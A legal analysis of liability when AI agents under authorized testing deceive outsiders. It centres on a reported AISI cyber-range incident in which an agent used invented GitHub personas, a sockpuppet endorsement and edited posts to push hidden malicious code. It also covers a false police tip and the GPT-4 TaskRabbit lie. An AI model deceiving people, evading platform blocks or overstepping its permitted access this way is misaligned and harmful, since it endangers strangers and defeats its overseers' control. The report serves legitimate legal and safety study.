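# Legal liability when an AI agent impersonates someone during authorized testing

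## What has happened when AI agents under test deceived real people?

AI companies, government institutes and private contractors test AI models to find out what they can do and what they will do without being asked. Many of these tests, or evaluations, now use AI agents, which are models connected to tools such as a browser or a command line that carry out a task over many steps with little human input. An agent with a live internet connection can write to people who don't know about the test, and in 2026 agents did so under false identities. Someone may be legally liable for this. The obvious candidates are the developer, which trained and supplies the model, and the evaluator, which sets the agent's task, runs the agent and controls the test conditions. Sometimes one company is both.

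It is also possible that nobody is liable. Most of the offences and civil claims that might apply require a person who meant to deceive or was at least careless, and in these cases no human wrote or approved the lies. No known court decision addresses this problem, so much of the law on it is argument by analogy with cases about human employees, human security testers and ordinary software. Those analogies depend heavily on the details of what happened.

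### The AISI test of July 2026

The clearest case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models went through the ranges 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorized. There were 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI cautions against inferring a general rate from so few events, and most of the 19 actions were part of one long line of activity by one agent.

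That run lasted 34.5 hours. Sarah Gooding recounts in *UK Cyber Test*, written for the software security company Socket, that the agent searched the public internet for words associated with the fictional network and found coincidental matches. These led it to two developers and a public software project, none of them connected to AISI. The project was myNetwork, a network-scanning program on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Using an account called miraholt31, the agent proposed a change to the program that looked like a bug fix but contained hidden malicious code. The change would take effect only if the project's maintainer, who decides what goes into the program, accepted it. Most of what the agent did next was aimed at getting that acceptance.

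The agent wrote to both developers under invented names. It also used invented names to send five file transfers through an online service. Two contained malicious files, and the other three urged the maintainer to accept the change and release it. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened them.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, was contributing to GitHub projects to improve his résumé after more than 20 internship rejections. Reuters, which identified him and checked his story against archived messages and emails, reports that he spotted the hidden code and posted a public warning on the project's page. The miraholt31 account replied that the change was harmless. A second account, also run by the agent, vouched for the code as "Lena Brandt", an engineer in Germany. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by the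 software developer Simon Willison (2026), shows the first account thanking the second for its "independent verification". Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's own Claude chatbot for a second opinion, and stood by his warning. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons". Demir did not learn that he had been arguing with software until AISI contacted him.

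The same diagram quotes a summary of the agent's reasoning as it prepared the second account's comment. According to the summary, the agent would delay the comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". If a human fraudster had written that in an email, a prosecutor would probably feature it prominently. But the line is weaker evidence than it looks because a smaller model wrote the summary, so it isn't a verbatim record of the agent's reasoning.

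Accounts differ on when the vouching began. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the agent posted endorsements from fake accounts before anyone had spotted the malware, and more afterwards. Reuters and SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) report that the second account appeared only after Demir's warning, and the diagram shows the same order. The diagram also shows one earlier fake message, in which the agent posed as a bot and announced that the change had approval, but that message was meant for other AI agents. The later timing is better supported, and it matters legally because it means the agent's post as "Lena Brandt" was a reply to a named person who was telling the truth, and so arguably an attempt to discredit him as well as to win over the maintainer.

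The agents' conduct also affected GitHub. It confirmed to AISI that the agents had broken its terms of service, and it suspended the accounts. According to Gooding, Mythos 5 posed as a human in another run to appeal against GitHub's suspension of an account. Code from that run also executed in at least 53 containers (sealed-off environments for running software) that GitHub operates, though AISI found no sign that it got any further. Demir's own test of the malicious code briefly gave the agent access to the container he was using. AISI found overall that the most serious attempts failed and that no real-world harm has come to light. That is probably right if harm means stolen data or infected users, but it leaves out the hours that Demir and the maintainer spent on the matter, and the possibility that brief access to somebody else's machine is itself a wrong.

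### Did any of the false identities belong to a real person?

Whether the agent invented Lena Brandt or copied a real person affects which laws apply, and press accounts give different impressions. Reuters wrote that the agent's second account was "masquerading as Lena Brandt, an engineer based in Germany", which could easily be read to mean that the agent had used a real engineer's name. AISI's wording suggests that the identity was invented. In the technical report, as Willison quotes it, the emails went out under "fabricated personas" and the second account was "masquerading as another human user". Gooding, working from the same report, refers to fabricated identities throughout. Neither Reuters nor SC Media reports finding a real Lena Brandt whose name or profile the agent had copied.

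So the agent probably invented her. This isn't proven, and even an invented Lena Brandt could easily share her name and job with a real German engineer. If such a person came forward and showed that the account had drawn on her profile, she would be another victim, with complaints separate from those of the people the agent tried to fool.

### What AISI had and had not arranged

Liability will depend more on a few facts about how AISI set up the test than on how dramatic the exchange was. AISI has voluntarily disclosed most of those facts.

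AISI had deliberately connected the agent to the open internet, partly so that it could download tools, so the agent did not have to break out of anything. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests and outputs. It was entitled to do this as a trusted tester, and did so because testing with the filters on would understate what a model can do. Both choices were common practice among evaluators, but they make it harder for AISI to argue that it played no part in what followed. The developers were also involved, because AISI needed their agreement to run the models without filters.

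AISI says that it never instructed the agent to deceive anyone, but that it also gave no specific instruction to stay off the open internet or to avoid social engineering, the security term for manipulating people into giving access. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study by AISI researchers, prints the agent's standing instructions in full in an appendix. The instructions describe the agent as an expert in a capture-the-flag competition, a contest in which players break into practice systems to find hidden strings of text. They urge it not to give up when a first approach fails and to try different methods and tools. They do not mention people. The notes that the agent carried forward during the run list things that were off limits, but every item is a machine or a block of network addresses.

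The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the published prompt and concluded that the models had broken no rules and had "found loopholes in the rules". That is a fair reading of the prompt, but it matters much less to liability than it seems to, because the rules of a test bind only those who take part in it. Demir had not agreed to AISI's prompt and gained nothing from its loopholes. The missing instruction does matter to whether AISI took enough care, which depends on whether a competent evaluator should have written one. AISI said it had not been clear that such instructions were necessary for models whose training was supposed to make them behave well.

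AISI concedes more about internet access: it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". A claimant's lawyer would quote that admission. AISI also had nobody watching the agent's messages as it sent them. Its general security systems flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, after the event, and staff then shut down the runs within about an hour.

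Some of the task prompts were also wrong. Agents on the harder of the two ranges sometimes received the prompt for the easier one. By Gooding's account, in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs this error put the intended way into the network out of bounds. An agent following its instructions to the letter would have concluded that no permitted solution existed. But in some runs agents behaved the same way with correct instructions, so AISI rightly doesn't attribute the whole episode to this mistake.

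In the follow-up study, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security challenges, none connected to the real internet, and measured how often eight models would go after uninvolved people such as software maintainers. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, while Anthropic's newer models did so in 1% or less. The researchers also tracked earlier steps such as creating a fake identity, which Opus 4.8 did in 27% of its attempts. The newer models' low scores are hard to interpret because those models were also much more likely to work out that they were in an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra's score may overstate the risk, since it usually stated in its reasoning that its surroundings were fake. Even with those doubts, an evaluator who gives a capable agent an impossible task and an open connection in December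 2026 would struggle to argue that fake accounts were an unforeseeable accident.

The study also confirms that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the test, although the agent had sometimes described the people it targeted as part of the exercise. It is unclear whether anyone has treated the affair as a possible crime. The Record asked the Cabinet Office whether the government had contacted the police and whether any affected party was considering legal action, but got no immediate answer.

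### A false witness in Philadelphia, and an older lie

OpenAI disclosed that its models had also gotten into real computer systems during tests that same summer, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the same of Anthropic's models. AISI noted that neither of those incidents involved deceiving people. The case most similar to AISI's came to light in October and was much smaller, but involved a more sensitive audience.

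On 18 July 2026, a week before the AISI runs began, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented witness account as a tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and disclosed it on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The report covered various unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune and The Business Times reported that month that the tip had been marked as spam and that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

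Anthropic said that in most of the cases in its report, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An outsider could criticize AISI for setting no rule against deceiving strangers. Where a model worked around an existing restriction, the evaluator can at least point to that precaution, and the question becomes whether a written limit was ever enough by itself. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic both made and ran the model, so there is also no division of roles to argue over. The ten weeks that passed are a separate problem, because police can discount a false lead quickly if somebody tells them it is false.

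Agents had deceived strangers during tests before 2026. OpenAI recounted the best-known example in the GPT-4 system card, a safety document published with the model in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, was testing whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

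The TaskRabbit exchange drew a great deal of press attention but no known lawsuit. It was brief, the stakes were trivial, and the worker presumably got paid. Researchers were closely involved in helping the model, whereas AISI's staff discovered the lies afterwards. This could leave the 2023 researchers in a weaker legal position on the question of knowledge, because a person who sees a lie going out and doesn't stop it knows about it, while AISI's staff can say they did not know. AISI wrote in its technical report that it had not previously seen deception "of this severity" aimed at a real person, unprompted, in the real world. Both the severity and the lack of prompting matter to that claim, because the TaskRabbit exchange was minor and researchers helped the model.

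### The parties, the false identities and the legal terms

The maintainer, the second developer, Demir, GitHub, the Philadelphia police and the TaskRabbit worker were all affected by an agent without having agreed to take part in a test. This report calls any person or organisation in that position an "outsider". Outsiders' interests can differ a good deal. The maintainer was the target of the deception. Demir was not, but the agent set out to make him look mistaken in public. GitHub's grievance is about its rules and its machines more than about being lied to, except over the appeal.

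Impersonation, in the broad sense of acting under a false identity, comes in three kinds, which the law treats differently. An agent can pose as a real person, which may harm both the person deceived and the person whose identity is used. It can pose as a person who does not exist. Or it can claim a false role, such as witness, police officer or independent reviewer, with or without a name. On the published evidence, none of the incidents clearly involves a real person's identity. The emails to the developers used invented people. "Lena Brandt" was an invented person who was also given a false role, as a disinterested user who had checked the code, and the deception depended mostly on that role. In the Philadelphia tip, the agent posed as a witness. In the TaskRabbit message, it claimed to be a human with poor eyesight.

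Any of these could in principle lead to criminal liability, civil liability, both or neither. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes to punish and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, the injured party sues, usually for money or an order to stop, and only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. Criminal law often punishes an attempt, or a lie that nobody believed, while a civil claim for deceit generally requires that someone relied on the lie and lost something as a result. AISI's finding that no harm resulted would therefore help somewhat in defending a lawsuit, but much less in defending a prosecution.

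Most crimes, and many civil claims, also require a mental element, which is a particular state of mind accompanying the act. Intent, the most demanding, means that the person aimed at the result. Knowledge means being aware of the relevant facts, for example that a statement is false. Recklessness means seeing a risk and taking it anyway, without good reason. Negligence means falling short of the care that a reasonable person would have taken, so someone can be negligent without having noticed the risk. A few offences require no mental element. In the AISI case, the comment from "Lena Brandt" looks like the product of an intent to deceive, but no law treats a model as a person who can have such an intent, and the people who might be prosecuted or sued did not know that the comment existed.

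Lawyers can close gaps like this with attribution, a set of rules that treat one party's acts or state of mind as another's. Attribution allows a company, which has no mind, to commit fraud through its directors. Agency law has a narrower version, in which a principal, the person for whom an agent acts, may be liable for what the agent does. "Agent" in that sense has always meant a person or a company, and whether the rules also cover an "AI agent" is disputed. An evaluator's first defence is likely to be authorization, which is permission from someone legally entitled to give it. AISI had permission from Anthropic and OpenAI to run their models with the filters off. It had no permission from GitHub, the maintainer or Demir, and a developer's consent to a test cannot replace theirs.

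## Does permission to run a test cover what the agent does on other people's systems?

An evaluation usually involves several permissions from different people. The developer lets the evaluator use its model, sometimes with the safety filters off. The evaluator tells the agent what it may do, usually in a prompt. The owner of each computer the agent reaches decides who may use it, either by issuing passwords or by opening it to the public. Computer misuse laws, the statutes against hacking, concern the owner's permission.

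Arrangements between developer and evaluator can't create a right to use somebody else's machine. AISI calls its agents' actions "unsanctioned", which means only that AISI had not approved them. The agent also read public web pages that nobody at AISI had told it to read, and this was no offence because the owners let anyone read them. If AISI had ordered the agent to send malware to a stranger, that act would have been sanctioned but much more likely to be a crime. The arrangements are still relevant to what the developer and evaluator each knew and intended, which may determine whether a particular person is guilty.

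### Two testers in an Iowa courthouse

Human testers have run into the same problem. On 11 September 2019, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, who worked for the security company Coalfire Labs, set off an alarm while breaking into the Dallas County Courthouse in Iowa. The Iowa Judicial Branch, the state's court system, had hired them to do it. De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) write in *De Mercurio and Wynn’s Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that their client had authorized physical tests at five locations. According to Briefly's news summary, *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*, the written rules explicitly allowed lockpicking if it caused no significant damage.

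The first officers to arrive accepted the explanation. Six of them told the two men they were free to go, according to the men's lawyer (Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*). But the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, then arrested them. Leonard maintained that the courthouse belonged to the county and that the state courts had no power to let anyone break into it. State officials had confirmed that the test was real, but the court administration later said it had not expected the testers to force their way into a building. The dispute was therefore about whether the client could give permission and how much it had given.

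The two men spent about 20 hours in jail on a charge of felony burglary. Prosecutors reduced the charge to trespass and dropped it in January 2020. De Mercurio and Wynn sued over the arrest, and on 21 January 2026 the defendants agreed to pay them $600,000. No court decided whether the state could consent to a break-in at a county building. The settlement ended the case without a ruling, so it does not confirm that their work was authorized, as they say it does.

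AISI has a weaker claim to permission than the Coalfire testers, who had a document signed by a body that at least held its hearings in the building. AISI had nothing comparable from any of the outsiders, and could not plausibly have thought that Anthropic or OpenAI could consent on their behalf. The Coalfire testers could also stop and explain themselves when challenged, whereas the agent in AISI's test responded to a challenge with a second fake account.

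### What the main US hacking statute prohibits

The 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to any "protected computer". In practice, that means almost any computer connected to the internet, including computers abroad if their use affects US commerce.

The best-known offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" and obtaining information from it. A person can also commit this offence by "exceeding authorized access", which means using permitted access to obtain or alter information they are not entitled to obtain or alter. A more serious version covers unauthorized access that furthers a fraud and gains the fraudster something of value. For all of these, the prosecution has to show that someone accessed a computer, or part of one, that was closed to them.

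A person can commit another offence without breaking into a computer, by knowingly causing the transmission of a program, code or command and, as a result, intentionally causing damage to a protected computer without authorization. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. The offence can apply even if the sender never used the victim's computer and had every right to use the service that carried the code. Congress also made it a crime to attempt any of these offences, so a prosecutor can bring charges even if the code hasn't worked.

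The CFAA also lets some victims sue, which is why several of the leading cases on authorization are disputes between companies.

### Is a false account unauthorized access?

*United States v. Drew* concerned a MySpace account that Lori Drew, a Missouri woman, helped run in the name of "Josh Evans", an invented 16-year-old boy. Those using the account befriended Megan Meier, a 13-year-old girl, and then turned on her. She killed herself in 2006. Prosecutors in Los Angeles, near MySpace's servers, argued that Drew had accessed those servers without authorization because MySpace's terms of service required truthful registration. A jury convicted Drew of misdemeanours under the CFAA, but the trial judge, George Wu, threw out the convictions in 2009. Wu accepted that deliberately breaching a site's terms might count as "unauthorized" access, but held that a criminal law which depended on those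 terms would be unconstitutionally vague, because website owners would in effect decide what was criminal, in terms that most users never read.

*Sandvig v. Barr* is closer to AI evaluation because it involved researchers, who wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers on recruitment sites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or sex. The sites' terms prohibited fake profiles, so the researchers asked a federal court in Washington to rule that the CFAA could not constitutionally apply to them. In 2020 Judge John Bates avoided the constitutional question by holding that the plan was not a crime under the CFAA, because breaking a site's terms was not enough for criminal liability, though it might have consequences in civil law. Other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling. The researchers had also planned to keep contact with real users to a minimum,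 so a tester whose agent opens an account to deceive a particular person would be a less sympathetic defendant.

The US Supreme Court gave this narrower reading much more authority in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used a police database to look up a licence plate for money. He was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. The court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the CFAA concerns which parts of a computer a person may enter, not why they enter. The majority described this as a "gates-up-or-down" test. It also said that the government's reading would have made ordinary behaviour criminal, such as using a pseudonym on Facebook. That example helps a defendant who used a false account, but the court left open in a footnote whether a gate has to be technical or can also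 be a contract or policy. The Justice Department has since adopted a policy against charging people merely for breaking a site's terms.

Two other cases make that less reassuring. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's social media accounts in one place, and it accessed Facebook with its customers' passwords and consent. Facebook sent it a letter demanding that it stop and blocked its internet addresses, but Power Ventures switched addresses and continued. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided in 2016 that a platform may revoke a third party's access even where users have willingly shared their credentials, and that continuing after a letter like Facebook's is unauthorized access. The court also said that a breach of the terms of use alone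 would not have been enough, so the letter and the block were decisive.

In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a data company copied LinkedIn profiles that anyone could see without logging in. LinkedIn sent a similar letter, but in 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ had probably not broken the CFAA, because pages open to everyone require no authorization. Later that year the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because its contractors had used false identities, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. The parties also agreed that LinkedIn could establish CFAA liability over fake accounts used to reach password-protected pages. An agreed judgment sets no precedent, but this one suggests that a false account carries more legal risk when someone uses it to see pages the public cannot.

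### Can the user of an AI agent give it permission to enter a site?

All of those cases involved people or ordinary software. The first federal appeals ruling on an AI agent under the CFAA came on 4 August 2026, in a suit Amazon had filed against the AI company Perplexity in November 2025. The suit concerned an assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser that could log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports Amazon's complaint that Perplexity did not disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person and had refused to stop. In March 2026, a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon, but the Ninth Circuit paused that order within days and set it aside in its August ruling.

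The court decided on narrower grounds than the result suggests. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the facts before the court, the person using that tool was the customer, who reached Amazon through their own computer. Perplexity itself had therefore not accessed Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory would expose ordinary customers to prosecution, and they relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

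ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) explains that the court focused on who was accessing Amazon, not on whether Perplexity had authorization. The ruling therefore doesn't mean that a user's permission overrides a site's refusal, and *Power Ventures* remains good law where a company does the accessing itself. In a comment on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, whose blog published it, quotes a footnote in which the court added that Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. The court also declined to say whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort (civil claims for wrongs such as deceit or negligence).

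Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling weakened site owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" and to protect the public from their "rogue actions" (MLex, 2026). Amazon could have cited AISI's report as evidence. The court denied the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something contradicted by data on its own servers. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, says Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The amended complaint is the latest known step. The August ruling concerned only a temporary order and was based on a limited record, so new facts could still change the outcome.

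For AI evaluation, the ruling favors the developer over the evaluator. If the agent is a tool, a court would look for the person using it, which in the July test was AISI. AISI chose the task and ran the agent on its own systems, which sent the traffic to GitHub. Anthropic's position resembles Perplexity's. But Goldman warns in the same comment that a provider that does more to help its users may cross "some undefined and currently invisible line" and become the one accessing the site. Switching off a model's cyber filters for a particular tester might be that kind of help. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had no outside user to point to.

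The comparison with Comet's customers is imperfect because they told the assistant to go to Amazon, whereas AISI never told its agent to go to GitHub. This difference matters because the CFAA punishes only intentional access. Treating the agent as a tool attributes its actions to the people using it, but makes it harder to show that any of them intended the access.

### The UK Computer Misuse Act

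The UK equivalent is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. The person doesn't have to succeed or obtain any information. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

An offense under section 3 carries up to ten years in prison. A person commits it by doing an unauthorized act in relation to a computer, knowing that the act is unauthorized and intending to impair a computer, a program or the reliability of data, or to hinder access to them. Recklessness about the impairment is enough in place of intent. Again, the offense doesn't require actual damage.

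Under section 17, access is unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control that kind of access to the program or data and does not have consent from someone who is. For section 3, the consent must come from a person who has responsibility for the computer and is entitled to decide whether the act may be done. On that wording, neither a developer's agreement with AISI nor AISI's own instructions could authorize anything on GitHub's servers. The Iowa sheriff's argument would also have had a clear statutory basis if the target had been a county computer in England.

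It is harder to say how far consent extends when an owner opens a system to everybody. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager who had been fired sent his former employer about five million emails, most of which appeared to come from one of its managers. The trial judge dismissed the case because a mail server exists to receive mail. The High Court disagreed, holding that a company which accepts emails in general does not consent to emails sent to disrupt its system. By the same reasoning, GitHub's invitation to the public to propose changes to software would not cover malware.

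English law may also cover false identities more directly than American law does. In *Zezev* (2002), an extradition case about hackers accused of breaking into the financial company Bloomberg's system and sending emails in another person's name, the High Court held that making a computer record information as coming from one person, when it came from another, impairs the reliability of its data. A prosecutor could cite that ruling against a fake endorsement. The comparison is imperfect because GitHub's records correctly showed that the comment came from the "Lena Brandt" account, and the falsehood was about who was behind the account. A court would probably look for a way to avoid holding that every invented name makes data unreliable, since a great many people with pseudonyms would then be committing the main element of a ten-year offence.

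UK courts can have jurisdiction even if the affected servers are abroad. Sections 4 and 5 require a "significant link" with the part of the UK concerned, which exists if the accused was there when they did the act or if the computer they targeted was there. Anyone who ran the AISI test from England would meet this condition even if every affected machine was in the United States. US prosecutors could also claim jurisdiction, since GitHub is an American company and Demir was in Texas. Whether AISI's status as part of the British state would protect it in either country is a separate question.

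### Applying both laws to the agent's acts

**Opening a false account.** GitHub lets the public sign up, so the gate was open in *Van Buren*'s sense. *Drew* and *Sandvig* both count against treating a breach of its registration rules as a crime. Many legitimate GitHub users also use pseudonyms. Its terms have long required a human to create each account, so the larger breach was probably that software signed up. GitHub confirmed a breach of its terms, but such a breach was not enough to sustain a conviction in *Drew*. Under section 1 of the British Act, the prosecutor would have to show that GitHub's consent did not extend to a user with a false name, and that the accused knew this. No well-known English case has treated a false name on an open service as enough.

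A prosecutor would have a stronger case over what the agents did after GitHub tried to stop them. AISI says that the agent got around some of GitHub's network restrictions, and that in another run an agent posed as a human to appeal against a suspension. Asking for an account back is not access, but returning under a new name after a suspension, or evading a block, would begin to resemble the conduct in *Power Ventures*. AISI could reply that GitHub had excluded an account without knowing who was behind it, while Facebook had written to Power Ventures directly. That would be a good argument, but only until someone at AISI learned of the suspension.

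The TaskRabbit exchange of 2023 raises the same difficulty about gates, because a CAPTCHA is a kind of technical barrier. In 2010 a federal judge in New Jersey refused to dismiss CFAA charges against ticket resellers whose software had defeated CAPTCHAs on a huge scale, and the defendants later pleaded guilty. Their conduct was very different from having a willing human solve one CAPTCHA. In the Philadelphia case, the police website invited tips from the public, so the false tip raised hardly any access problem.

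**Posting comments.** The agent used the accounts in the ordinary way to post comments. The "Lena Brandt" post did not open a restricted part of GitHub or impair a computer, so there is little basis for a CFAA charge. AISI also says that the agent edited its earlier activity to appear harmless after Demir's warning. Those edits would be evidence of concealment, but GitHub lets users edit their own posts, and the CFAA prohibits altering only what one is *not* entitled to alter. In England, *Zezev* makes a charge arguable, though it would be an odd way to prosecute deception.

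The case becomes much stronger when the agent proposes malicious code, because the American damage offence doesn't depend on whether the agent was entitled to have an account. The agent sent code, hid what it did and tried to get it released to users who hadn't consented. Because the maintainer refused the code, the charge would be attempt, which requires intent to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it. Uploading the code and then pushing for its approval would easily be a substantial step if a human had done it. The penalty depends partly on the harm the code would have caused. If it would have damaged ten or more computers within a year, the maximum is ten years in prison, and a program with a public user base could easily reach that number.

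The charge would depend largely on what the code was built to do. Code that corrupts or disables a system plainly causes damage. Code that only opens a way in or copies data out fits attempted unauthorized access better, although a prosecutor could argue that secretly changing a program impairs its integrity. Under section 3 of the British Act, the offence could be complete on upload even if no impairment occurs, so there would be no need to charge an attempt. The prosecution would also have stronger facts than in a case based on the account alone, since nobody could seriously believe that GitHub or the maintainer consented to hidden malware.

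Some of the code ran in GitHub's containers and in Demir's. Demir chose to run code he found suspicious, but agreeing to examine a program is different from giving its author access to the computer. The agent's brief access to Demir's container may be the clearest example in the AISI case of completed access to an outsider's computer. But the container was designed for unsafe code, so a prosecutor might well consider the access too minor to charge.

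The law firm Lowenstein Sandler sees breach of the platform's terms as perhaps the most immediate basis for liability in the AISI case, and mentions the CFAA in connection with the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. That contrast is fair for unauthorized access, because the OpenAI and Anthropic models entered systems that were closed to them. By the firm's account, OpenAI's models spent about four and a half days inside the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's got into those of three organisations. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement. But the firm's emphasis on contract gives too little weight to the malicious code in AISI's case, because the CFAA's damage offence doesn't require an intrusion.

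All of this assumes that the defendant had the required state of mind. For the American offence, the defendant must have knowingly caused the transmission and intended the damage. In Britain, recklessness is enough under section 3 for the impairment, but the accused must still have known that the act was unauthorized, and AISI's staff did not know that any act had occurred.

**Sending a harmful file.** The legal analysis of the two file transfers that contained malicious files is similar to that of the code proposal but simpler, because no maintainer stood between the file and the target and nobody had invited the agent to send anything. Opening a file would not have counted as consent, since the recipient would not have known what they were agreeing to. Without proof that anyone opened one, the charge in the United States would again be attempt. In Britain, section 3A also makes it an offence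 to supply an article, which includes a program, intending that someone use it to commit computer misuse.

The agent also planted instructions where it expected other people's AI coding tools to read and run them. The CFAA's phrase "program, information, code, or command" seems broad enough to cover ordinary English sentences that make a machine do something harmful, though no court is known to have decided this.

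The other three transfers contained only messages meant to persuade. They would be powerful evidence as part of the plan to spread the code, but taken alone they were false messages that reached a person through a service open to the public. If they were criminal in themselves, it was because they were deliberately false.

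## When is acting under a false identity a crime in itself?

Neither the United States nor England has a general offence of using a false name. Their legislatures have instead criminalised particular lies based on what they threaten, such as a person's property or identity, or the work of the police and other public bodies. An agent's messages can therefore be thoroughly dishonest and still fall outside all of these offences.

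The simplest way to test whether the documented lies are crimes in themselves is to imagine that a human told them for the purpose the agent appeared to have. Deciding whose intent a court would consider is a separate and harder problem.

### Is approval of a code change property?

Wire fraud, the main US federal offence for lies told online, carries up to 20 years in prison. In *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court said it requires a scheme to obtain money or property through false or fraudulent statements. The offender must also use an interstate or international communication, such as a message sent from Britain to GitHub. The scheme doesn't have to succeed, so the maintainer's refusal of the code would be no defence.

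The lie must also be material, which roughly means that it must matter to the person making the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, describes two tests that the court mentioned without choosing between them. Under the looser test, a lie is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it, or if the liar knew or should have known that the recipient would. Under the stricter test, the lie must go to the essence of the bargain. The "Lena Brandt" comment should be material under both tests. In the diagram that Willison reproduces, the account claims to have reviewed the code personally and found no malware, and few things matter more to a maintainer than whether a change contains malware.

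The property requirement is much harder to meet. In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), a lawyer had helped hide who really owned a business applying to Louisiana for video poker licences. The Supreme Court held that he had not deprived the state of property, because an unissued licence is only an exercise of the state's power to regulate. A maintainer's approval looks similar, since it is a permission that may be valuable to the recipient but isn't something the maintainer owns and hands over. A prosecutor could reply that the maintainer is a private person in charge of his own project, not a regulator, but that difference doesn't make his approval property.

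In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), two New Jersey officials had closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge to punish a local mayor, and pretended the closure was for a traffic study. It cost public money, partly for extra toll collectors. The court threw out the convictions because that cost was an "incidental byproduct" and the officials had not been trying to obtain it. The hours that Demir and the maintainer spent on the malicious code are a similar loss, because the agent had no use for them.

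Prosecutors might instead argue that the agent deprived the maintainer of information he needed to control his own project. The Supreme Court rejected a very similar theory in 2023, in a case about rigged bidding for development contracts in New York State. According to SCOTUSblog's *Ciminelli v. United States*, the court held that depriving someone of "potentially valuable economic information" cannot support a conviction because the right to control one's assets is not a traditional property interest. A maintainer who doesn't know that his two correspondents are the same agent has lost useful information, but that loss isn't enough for a conviction.

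In *Kousisis*, by contrast, the court upheld fraud convictions. A painting company had won contracts for a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia by promising to buy its supplies from a disadvantaged business, but it used that business only to pass invoices along. The painting was satisfactory, and the company made more than $20 million in gross profit. The court held that obtaining money through a material lie was fraud, whether or not the company had meant to leave the state worse off. A prosecutor in the AISI case would therefore not have to show an intent to cause financial loss. But the lie would still have to be aimed at obtaining money or property, and approval is neither.

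### Is access gained through the approval property?

The prosecutor would do better to focus on what would have happened if the maintainer had accepted the change. The malicious code could then have run on the computers of people who used the program, and it might have taken their data or used their computing power. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a newspaper's confidential business information was property. In *Kelly*, it accepted that a scheme to obtain employees' labour could count as property fraud if the labour was what the fraudster wanted. Computing power, which the owner also pays for, seems at least as close to traditional property as labour is.

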